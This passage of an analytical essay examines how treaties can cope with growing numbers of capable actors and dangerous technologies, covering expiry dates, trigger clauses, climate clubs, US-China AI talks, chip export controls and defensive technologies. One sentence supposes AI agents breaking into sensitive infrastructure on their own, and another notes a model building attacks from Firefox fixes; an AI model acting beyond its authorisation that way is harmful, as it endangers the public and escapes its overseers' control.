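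The treaty's legal obligations do not depend on a final document, and SWP rejects some diplomats' earlier warning that another failed review would be catastrophic for the treaty. But if nothing happens when a review fails, governments that like the existing rules have little reason to compromise, which limits what reviews can achieve.

### Amendment without full ratification

An ordinary amendment binds only the governments that ratify it, and many take years to do so even if they have no objection. Some treaties therefore treat silence as consent. Suppose 90% of members would accept a change, but only half of those would get it through their parliaments within five years. Under ordinary ratification, the change would bind 45% of members after five years. If silence counted as consent, it would bind 90% much sooner.

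The 1946 whaling convention lets members revise its catch limits without negotiating a new treaty. The limits are in a schedule that members can change by a three-quarters vote, and a change binds every member that does not object in time. In 1982 members used this procedure to suspend commercial whaling, by a vote of 25 to 7.

This procedure overcomes delay, but it does not bind a member that objects. Norway objected to the suspension and legally resumed commercial whaling in 1993 while remaining a member. The Montreal Protocol is stricter, since a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind even members that voted against them. Governments are unlikely to give others that power over their main weapons, so this stricter rule is probably hardest to get where a single hold-out is most dangerous.

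### Expiry dates

Governments often put expiry dates in their agreements. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) reports that just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones had a limited term. In an earlier count, which Onderco cites, she found that about half of security treaties did, with an average term of five years.

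She attributes this to uncertainty. In Koremenos (2019), *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, one set of coders judged whether later events could greatly change who gained from an agreement, or whether nobody knew how it would work in practice. About 60% of the agreements met this standard. Different coders recorded each agreement's terms, so knowledge of the terms could not influence the judgements about uncertainty. Agreements made under high uncertainty were more likely to have an end date. The theory in Koremenos (2005), *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, also predicts that governments will use end dates more if they are risk-averse, and less if the dates are burdensome to use.

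Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which raised and stabilised prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries expected their harvests to grow. A permanent division would have been extremely hard to negotiate, so the members agreed on a temporary one. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the last.

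A temporary agreement can be easier to keep because its terms can be reset. Suppose two exporters together earn 10 a year under an agreement, split 7 and 3, and would earn 5 and 2 without it. Both gain from staying. If the smaller exporter grows until it could earn 4 alone, it will leave an agreement that still pays it 3. If the two can instead reset the shares to 5.5 and 4.5, both again gain from staying.

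Renegotiation is worth less when governments cannot tell how well an agreement is working. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos uses "noise" to mean variation in results that the agreement did not cause. Noise is severe for rare catastrophes. If a treaty halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, the chance of twenty years without one rises only from about 67% to 82%. Governments would learn more from inspections, near misses and laboratory research than from counting disasters.

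Koremenos's data are good evidence that governments choose end dates for a reason, and not from lack of commitment. They are weaker evidence that end dates improve results, because governments choose both the subject and the length of each agreement. She also notes that two-party agreements are easier to replace than those with many parties. If the number of capable states grows during an agreement's term, its members may find renewal harder than they expected.

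Renegotiation, like an end date, lets states make use of new knowledge. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that states renegotiate investment treaties when they learn the legal and political implications of their commitments. These treaties have only two parties, so they are weak evidence about revising a treaty with 190 parties.

### The 25-year term of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

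The first American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date. America's European allies objected because they feared for their security and their industries. Italy's delegate warned that an "iron corset" on future generations might burst, and Switzerland thought a permanent commitment hardly conceivable in such a fast-changing field. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with a right to leave at the end of each term on six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected this as too easy an exit, and the two superpowers settled on 25 years, although Germany had wanted five to ten.

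The treaty's limited term appears to have helped get signatures, since it met a central demand of governments that distrusted the treaty. The treaty then stayed in force while opposition to making it permanent faded, and by 1995 the European allies no longer objected. Onderco attributes this change partly to American military help and partly to a growing belief that nuclear weapons were undesirable.

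The term did much less to improve the rules. In 1995 many governments wanted to use the decision to press the nuclear powers to disarm. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states and secured an indefinite extension without conditions. Members got a strengthened review process, but the bargain in the treaty's text stayed the same. A deadline gives every government a chance to bargain, but the most powerful may gain the most from it.

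Short terms also discourage investment. Suppose it costs a factory owner 12 to switch to a safer process, which then saves 2 a year while a treaty lasts. A five-year treaty saves the owner only 10, so the owner will switch only if the chance of a five-year renewal is above 20%.

*Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) models a clean technology that gets cheaper to use as more countries adopt it. The leading countries gain from adopting it only if others follow, and the others follow only if the leaders have started. Either every country adopts it or none does, depending on whether the leaders expect the others to follow. Narita and Wagner suggest that a long-term target can align these expectations, and note that such changes take longer than Kyoto's five-year commitment period. Governments could therefore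 make a treaty's aims permanent and revise only its yearly limits.

### Triggers tied to agreed measurements

A trigger clause lets governments agree now on a rule that takes effect only if a measurement reaches a certain level. The commission set up under the 1980 convention on Antarctic marine life uses one for krill, small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. In the main fishing area, members may catch no more than 620,000 tonnes a year until they agree how to divide a larger quota among smaller zones. In 2025 the catch reached this level for the first time, and the fishery closed early.

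Governments may accept a trigger because they doubt it will ever apply. Suppose a government would lose 20 units of benefit if a limit took effect, and it puts the chance of that at 5%. Its expected loss is only 1 unit, so it may sign in return for a small benefit.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, applies this idea to outer space in *How to Make the Future Better*. Governments do not seriously discuss large-scale use of space resources, presumably because they think it is very unlikely within 10 to 30 years. He suggests rules that would take effect only if, for example, the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A clause requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system might meet little resistance today.

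But once a government expects the trigger to apply, the expected cost rises to 20, and it has a reason to leave or to dispute the measurement. The agreed quantity may also be a poor measure of the danger. In 2024 members of the krill commission failed to renew a separate rule that spread the catch over several areas, so boats could concentrate near the Antarctic Peninsula while the total stayed within the limit. For a new technology, negotiators have to choose what to measure when they know least about which measurement will matter.

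### MacAskill's temporary commitments

MacAskill proposes making all major new laws and institutions "explicitly temporary", so that they end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. He mentions Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should expire after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living. If AI greatly speeds up events, the period could be measured in computation instead of years.

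His main example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments created it under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones five years later, which took effect four years after that. He reports that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. He thinks temporary terms suit questions that people are not yet wise enough to decide, such as the use of space resources, the rights of AI systems, or the governance of an international project to build advanced AI. He describes his proposals as briefly sketched and not deeply vetted, and expects many to prove misguided.

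The proposal matters more if he is right that decisions will soon become much harder to reverse. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that values and institutions have kept changing partly because rulers die, cannot choose the values of their successors, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, might remove these limits:

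- Rulers could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and keep copies of the original to check that later versions had not drifted from it.
- People, or digital copies of them, could live and hold power indefinitely.
- People could choose the values of the next generation, most of whom would probably be AI systems, and could fix their own beliefs permanently.

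Other developments could remove the shocks that have upset such plans. A single dominant power would have no foreign rivals, and a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face no disruptive inventions. A short period of entrenchment might also lead to a longer one, for example if rulers used a secure decade to develop ways of keeping power for a century. MacAskill (2025) calls this possibility "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*.

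Treaties could become more durable as well. Two countries might design all their military and police AI systems to obey an agreement, and inspect each other's systems to confirm that they do. This would largely solve the enforcement problem that makes cooperation fragile, and MacAskill thinks some such treaties would benefit both sides. But any mistakes written into a treaty would last as long as the treaty itself.

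The argument depends on several uncertain steps. Engineers would have to build AGI, make it follow a complicated text faithfully for a very long time, and let rivals verify that it does. MacAskill is not confident that these things will happen, but considers them likely enough to plan for. He answers the objection that almost nothing in history has lasted this way by comparing civilisation to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The analogy shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it does not show that civilisation is about to settle.

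An expiry date is also weak protection against the rulers he fears most. A government that controls the army and the vote on renewal can renew its own powers. The expiry date would help mainly if other people still had enough power to enforce it when it arrived.

### Are revisable rules weak rules?

Governments may prefer flexible rules because they intend to escape them. A state that expects to leave in five years may not close any factories, and its rivals will know this. An expiry date can also end an agreement that was working, as New START's did in 2026.

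Koremenos replies that the length of a commitment does not measure how much it changes what governments do. A government may readily sign a permanent treaty that is too vague to require any change. She argues that the temporary coffee agreements required larger departures from normal policy than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did. The comparison shows that a treaty can be both temporary and demanding, although one comparison between such different subjects cannot show that temporary rules are usually stronger.

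The danger of losing a good agreement depends largely on what happens if members fail to decide. If the old rules lapse, each renewal again risks leaving members with no agreement. With a 20% chance of failure and a 15% improvement after success, renewal is again worth 0.92, compared with 1 for keeping the old rules. If the old rules continue until members agree on new ones, renewal is worth 0.8 × 1.15 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.12. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the danger in a similar way. In 1995 members had to choose between an indefinite extension and one or more further fixed periods, and the text did not offer immediate expiry.

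The drawback of continuing the old rules by default is that governments that like them can block the talks. If this lowers the chance of improvement from 80% to 30%, the value falls to 1.045. Continuing the rules is still better than letting a useful restraint lapse, but it leaves a poor one in place for longer. A limit on a weapon should continue unless members replace it. The opposite default is safer for institutions that hold power over others, so the authority of an international AI project should end unless members renew it.

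## Fewer parties, stronger authority, or less need for agreement

Expiry dates and review clauses are useful only once governments have reached an agreement. When so many states, firms and people are involved that they can't reach one, governments can instead make agreements among fewer parties, keep newcomers from gaining the capability, give one body authority over everyone, or protect themselves well enough to depend less on what others do.

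### Clubs that charge outsiders

In the economists' pollution model, only a small group restrains itself because outsiders get the benefits for free. A *club* tries to change this by making membership valuable and staying outside costly. The economist William Nordhaus proposed the best-known example in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content. An outsider would avoid the cost of cutting emissions but sell less to members.

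Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions. Without a tariff, the only stable groups cut their emissions very little. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in all or nearly all of the regions. At $100, even a 10% tariff was not enough.

The likely reason is that the cost of membership rises faster than the carbon price. If each extra dollar on the price cuts emissions by the same amount, the total cost rises with the square of the price, because both the tons cut and the average cost per ton grow in proportion to it. Raising the price from $25 to $100 then makes membership sixteen times as expensive, while a 2% tariff costs an outsider the same as before. A club can therefore enforce modest limits much more easily than strict ones.

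Barrett's objection that penalties often hurt the states that impose them applies less to this tariff. A large group of buyers usually gains from a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their sales. But the members would lose this gain if outsiders imposed tariffs in return. Nordhaus would therefore amend trade law to allow the club's tariff and forbid retaliation, which would itself require agreement among many trading nations.

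Governments have hardly tried using clubs that charge outsiders to address climate change. The G7, a group of rich democracies, founded a Climate Club in 2022 that had 36 members a year later, but it does not charge outsiders anything. The best real evidence still comes from the Montreal Protocol and its trade restrictions. Clubs are less promising for weapons. North Korea, for example, has kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions much harsher than a tariff.

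Another objection is that a few governments would make rules for everyone. China's foreign ministry raised it in November 2026, when a reporter asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Its spokeswoman said that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form "closed and exclusive small circles", according to China News Service's *关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). China has an interest in saying so, because the agreement is part of its rival's effort to organise the industry. But outsiders who had no say in a rule do have less reason to obey it.

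This objection is weak when a group limits only its own members. The United States and the Soviet Union did not need anyone's permission to limit their own missiles. The objection is much stronger when a club taxes a poor country's exports until that country adopts a carbon price it had no part in setting. The club can offer poor members money or more time, as the Montreal Protocol did, but this costs its founders more.

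### The American-Chinese dialogue on AI

The smallest possible group has two members. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government said it would take place "in November".

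Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that a separate session was due on the 27th, but there is no confirmation that it took place.

The main result of the Shenzhen meeting was an understanding about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first describes it as covering "any military decisions" and then only "major military actions". These are very different commitments, and there is no text to check them against. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The understanding is broader but vaguer than the one from 2024, when Xi and President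 Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The incident channel could be more useful. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what would happen if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it is not attacking deliberately. A channel would help, but the governments still have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

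Having only two parties has made a quick start possible but has not produced any limits on the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term, "super intelligence". His remark illustrates the relative-gains problem, which is most difficult when there are only two rivals.

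Even so, an agreement between the United States and China could achieve a lot if both governments wanted one. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so limits that both countries enforced on their own firms would cover most AI capability. The agreement would cover less as the technology spread to other countries.

### Controlling supplies

Export controls can slow this spread. The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. According to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險*, data centres outside China now need an American licence to rent computing power from American chips to Chinese companies. The rules also require special licences to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips go to American companies.

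HK01 cites an October estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American chips would still provide about 65% of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Nearly half of that, or about 30% of the total, would be rented abroad. This suggests the controls could have a large effect, but perhaps not for long. If China lost the whole 65% and increased the remaining 35% by half each year, it would regain its earlier total in a little over two and a half years. It would still be behind any rival that had kept growing in the meantime.

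The main objection to controls is that they encourage the target to make its own supplies. Trump acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to sell them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Controls can also damage the relations an agreement needs. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

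Nuclear controls have a longer record. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their restrictions. Under American pressure, France cancelled sales of plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and then to Pakistan. South Korea did not build a bomb, but Pakistan did, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Controls can therefore delay a determined government and perhaps discourage a hesitant one, but they rarely stop both from getting a bomb.

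### Technology in return for restraint

A country that leads in a technology can also give its rivals a reason not to catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models a technology race between a leader and a laggard. Each country builds up knowledge, and advances come at unpredictable times. Advances bring benefits, but some of them harm both countries when first used. The first country to reach a decisive milestone gains a large advantage, and the other suffers a loss. Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

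Paying the laggard to stop is less likely to work than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays a little each year, its lead grows until the laggard can no longer catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and continue racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so both countries have a reason to keep complying.

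Stafford and Trager find that the gap between the leader and the laggard must sometimes be neither too small nor too large for them to reach an agreement. Invented numbers illustrate one reason. Suppose coming first is worth 100, ordinary research in the dangerous field is worth 5 to the laggard, and the leader loses half as much from sharing as the laggard gains. To stop, the laggard must receive 100 times its chance of coming first, plus 5. If it stops, the leader gains 100 times that same chance.

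| Gap | Laggard's chance of coming first | Laggard needs | Leader could share | Leader's gain if the laggard stops | Leader's cost of a deal | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Small | 45% | 50 | 10 | 45 | 25 | No deal, since the leader has too little to offer |
| Medium | 20% | 25 | 30 | 20 | 12.5 | Deal |
| Large | 2% | 7 | 60 | 2 | 3.5 | No deal, since the leader gains too little |

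The opportunity for such a bargain can therefore close if the leader pulls too far ahead or the laggard catches up. This form of lock-out does not depend on the number of states.

Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can work when neither country can monitor the other perfectly. Their model has only one laggard, though. If there were ten, each would need a reason to stay out of the race. Knowledge has an advantage over money, since sharing it with a tenth country costs little more than sharing it with nine. But each recipient can leak it, and the leader must be able to separate useful discoveries from dangerous ones.

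Nuclear technology shows how hard this separation can be. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civil nuclear technology helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. But in a 2009 study of more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats.

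Another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, disputed the link in 2017. He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes make a bomb easier to build, but they also attract scrutiny and give governments more to lose from sanctions. Fuhrmann's result is also hard to interpret because governments that already want a bomb have an extra reason to ask for civil help. The evidence probably justifies caution about plants that make bomb material, but not rejecting inspected power reactors as part of a bargain.

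### One authority for everyone

Clubs, supply controls and technology bargains all leave some actors out, while a world authority would cover everyone. In his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom considers two capacities that could protect civilisation from almost any invention. *Preventive policing* would stop individuals and small groups before they could use a cheap weapon of mass destruction. *Global governance* would stop states from attacking one another or letting small harms accumulate into a disaster.

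The policing would have to be extremely reliable. If 100 groups a year try to use such a weapon and the police stop each one with 99% probability, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 63% a year. Reducing this to 1% requires stopping each group with 99.99% probability, in every country. To illustrate what this might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which computers monitor for suspicious behaviour.

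Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a different reason to consider world government. He worries that competition could take the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the rise of agriculture. Farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer without anyone deciding that they should.

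Assadi describes three conditions that could let people choose instead:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want.
- Strong coordination among separate states could do the same.
- A strong advantage for defenders could let each community ignore its competitors.

If competition decides the future whenever all three conditions are absent, the chance of that outcome is at least the chance that all three are absent. Suppose there is a 70% chance of having no world government, a 60% chance of also lacking strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of also lacking a defensive advantage if both are absent. The chance that all three are absent is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. Assadi does not defend any particular figures. He argues that to dismiss the possibility, people need to be very confident that at least one of the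 conditions will hold, or fairly confident about several. He leaves open how bad such a future would be.

### The danger of a permanent bad regime

A world government could be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that foreign competition helps bring down totalitarian governments, because their people can see that others live better. A world government would have no foreign competitors. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained.

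These are one economist's guesses, but they can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a world authority reduces the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.02% but has a 25% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Over 500 years, the chance of catastrophe without the authority is about 63%, and the chance of either catastrophe or tyranny with it is about 32%. If the yearly risk is only 0.05% to begin with and the authority again reduces it tenfold, the chances are about 22% without it and 27% with it. The authority is then the more dangerous choice, even if tyranny is no worse than catastrophe. The case for a world authority therefore depends on the yearly risk, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

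States would also have to consent, unless one of them conquered the rest. The 1946 Baruch Plan failed even though it would have given an international body authority over only one technology. The essay *What if states don't listen?* argues that reducing existential risks often requires restricting states' sovereignty, because some governments will refuse to cooperate even if they have the knowledge and money. It denies that this means a world government. It cites the WTO as evidence that great powers can accept outside rulings, saying that the United States has lost nearly half of its cases there and China a third.

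The WTO is a less encouraging example than the essay suggests. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from becoming final by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. Powerful states accepted rulings while they valued the system, but they could disable it once they stopped valuing it.

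The essay also cites Indonesia, which stopped sharing H5N1 flu virus samples with foreign laboratories in the 2000s. Indonesia objected that foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines it could not afford. In 2011, World Health Organization members agreed on a framework that links sample sharing to vaccine access. Governments thus dealt with the refusal by bargaining, without overriding anyone's sovereignty. Bargaining will not work with every state, but a state that seems simply to refuse may want better terms.

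### Protection that needs fewer agreements

Assadi's third condition, a strong advantage for defenders, could come about without world government or a treaty that everyone signs. In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) later distinguished technologies that make another technology safer from those that defend against its misuse and those that replace it with something less dangerous. A country can often speed up a protective technology alone, whereas slowing down a dangerous one usually requires others to cooperate.

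Some measures protect a country whatever its neighbours do. Suppose each person who catches a new virus would infect three others. If better ventilation, masks and rapid tests prevent 75% of infections, each person infects only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 others on average, and outbreaks die out. An infected traveller leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 cases, including the traveller's own. The country does not have to wait for its neighbours to take the same measures, though it benefits if they do because fewer infected travellers arrive.

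One laboratory may be enough to invent a vaccine, but using it can still require many countries to cooperate. Eradicating smallpox, for example, took vaccination and surveillance in every country where the disease remained. A protective technology therefore reduces the need for agreement most when a country can both invent and use it alone.

Resilience, the ability to survive and recover from a disaster, also helps against dangers that nobody has identified. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, separate preventing a disaster, stopping it from growing, and surviving it. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of starting, then a 20% chance of becoming global, and then a 5% chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves the total, so food stores or protected refuges could reduce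 extinction risk as much as a treaty that halved the chance of a disaster starting. But the treaty would also halve the expected number of deaths from disasters that humanity survives, and refuges would prevent few of those deaths.

### When protection helps an attacker

Some kinds of protection increase the danger to others, and so create a new subject for negotiation. Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop ten. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 90 of the rival's missiles, the shield can stop all ten that remain. Fearing this, the rival may build more missiles or plan to strike first. Partly for this reason, the superpowers limited missile defences by treaty in 1972.

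Defensive research can also produce the means of attack. Scientists who develop vaccines against biological weapons often have to keep dangerous pathogens. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. A later review by the National Academies, however, found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. A security update can likewise show attackers the weakness it repairs. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks from Firefox fixes.

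When attackers and defenders both increase their effort, this can favour attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same independent chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If both find 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 to use. It has 25 if both find 50%, and about one if both find 99%.

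Better AI tools for finding flaws could therefore make software less secure for some years and much more secure afterwards. This depends on defenders being able to repair the flaws they find. Repairing software is much easier than making a human population immune to every pathogen someone might design, so the pattern is less reassuring for biology.

### Matching the response to the problem

The three kinds of growth call for different responses. The table gives the main use and limit of each one.

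| Response | More capable states | More capable firms, groups and individuals | More dangerous technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups and clubs | Useful if outsiders depend on the members' trade | Useful only if members can police their own territory | Can cover new subjects, but members must agree on each |
| Supply controls and technology bargains | Delay or discourage newcomers while the leader has something scarce | Controls work if a few suppliers serve everyone; bargains need someone able to make a binding promise | Need a different scarce input or bargain for each technology |
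| World authority | Removes hold-outs, if states consent | Requires very intrusive policing | Could act without a new treaty each time |
| Protection and resilience | Useful unless they encourage an arms race | Useful even if nobody can identify the attacker | General protection covers several dangers, including unknown ones |

Supply controls and protection work well together because controls usually weaken over time. If governments can keep a dangerous biological technique among a few laboratories for five years, they can use that time to improve ventilation, stockpile masks and develop vaccines. Without these preparations, they will face the same danger later, with more people able to cause it.
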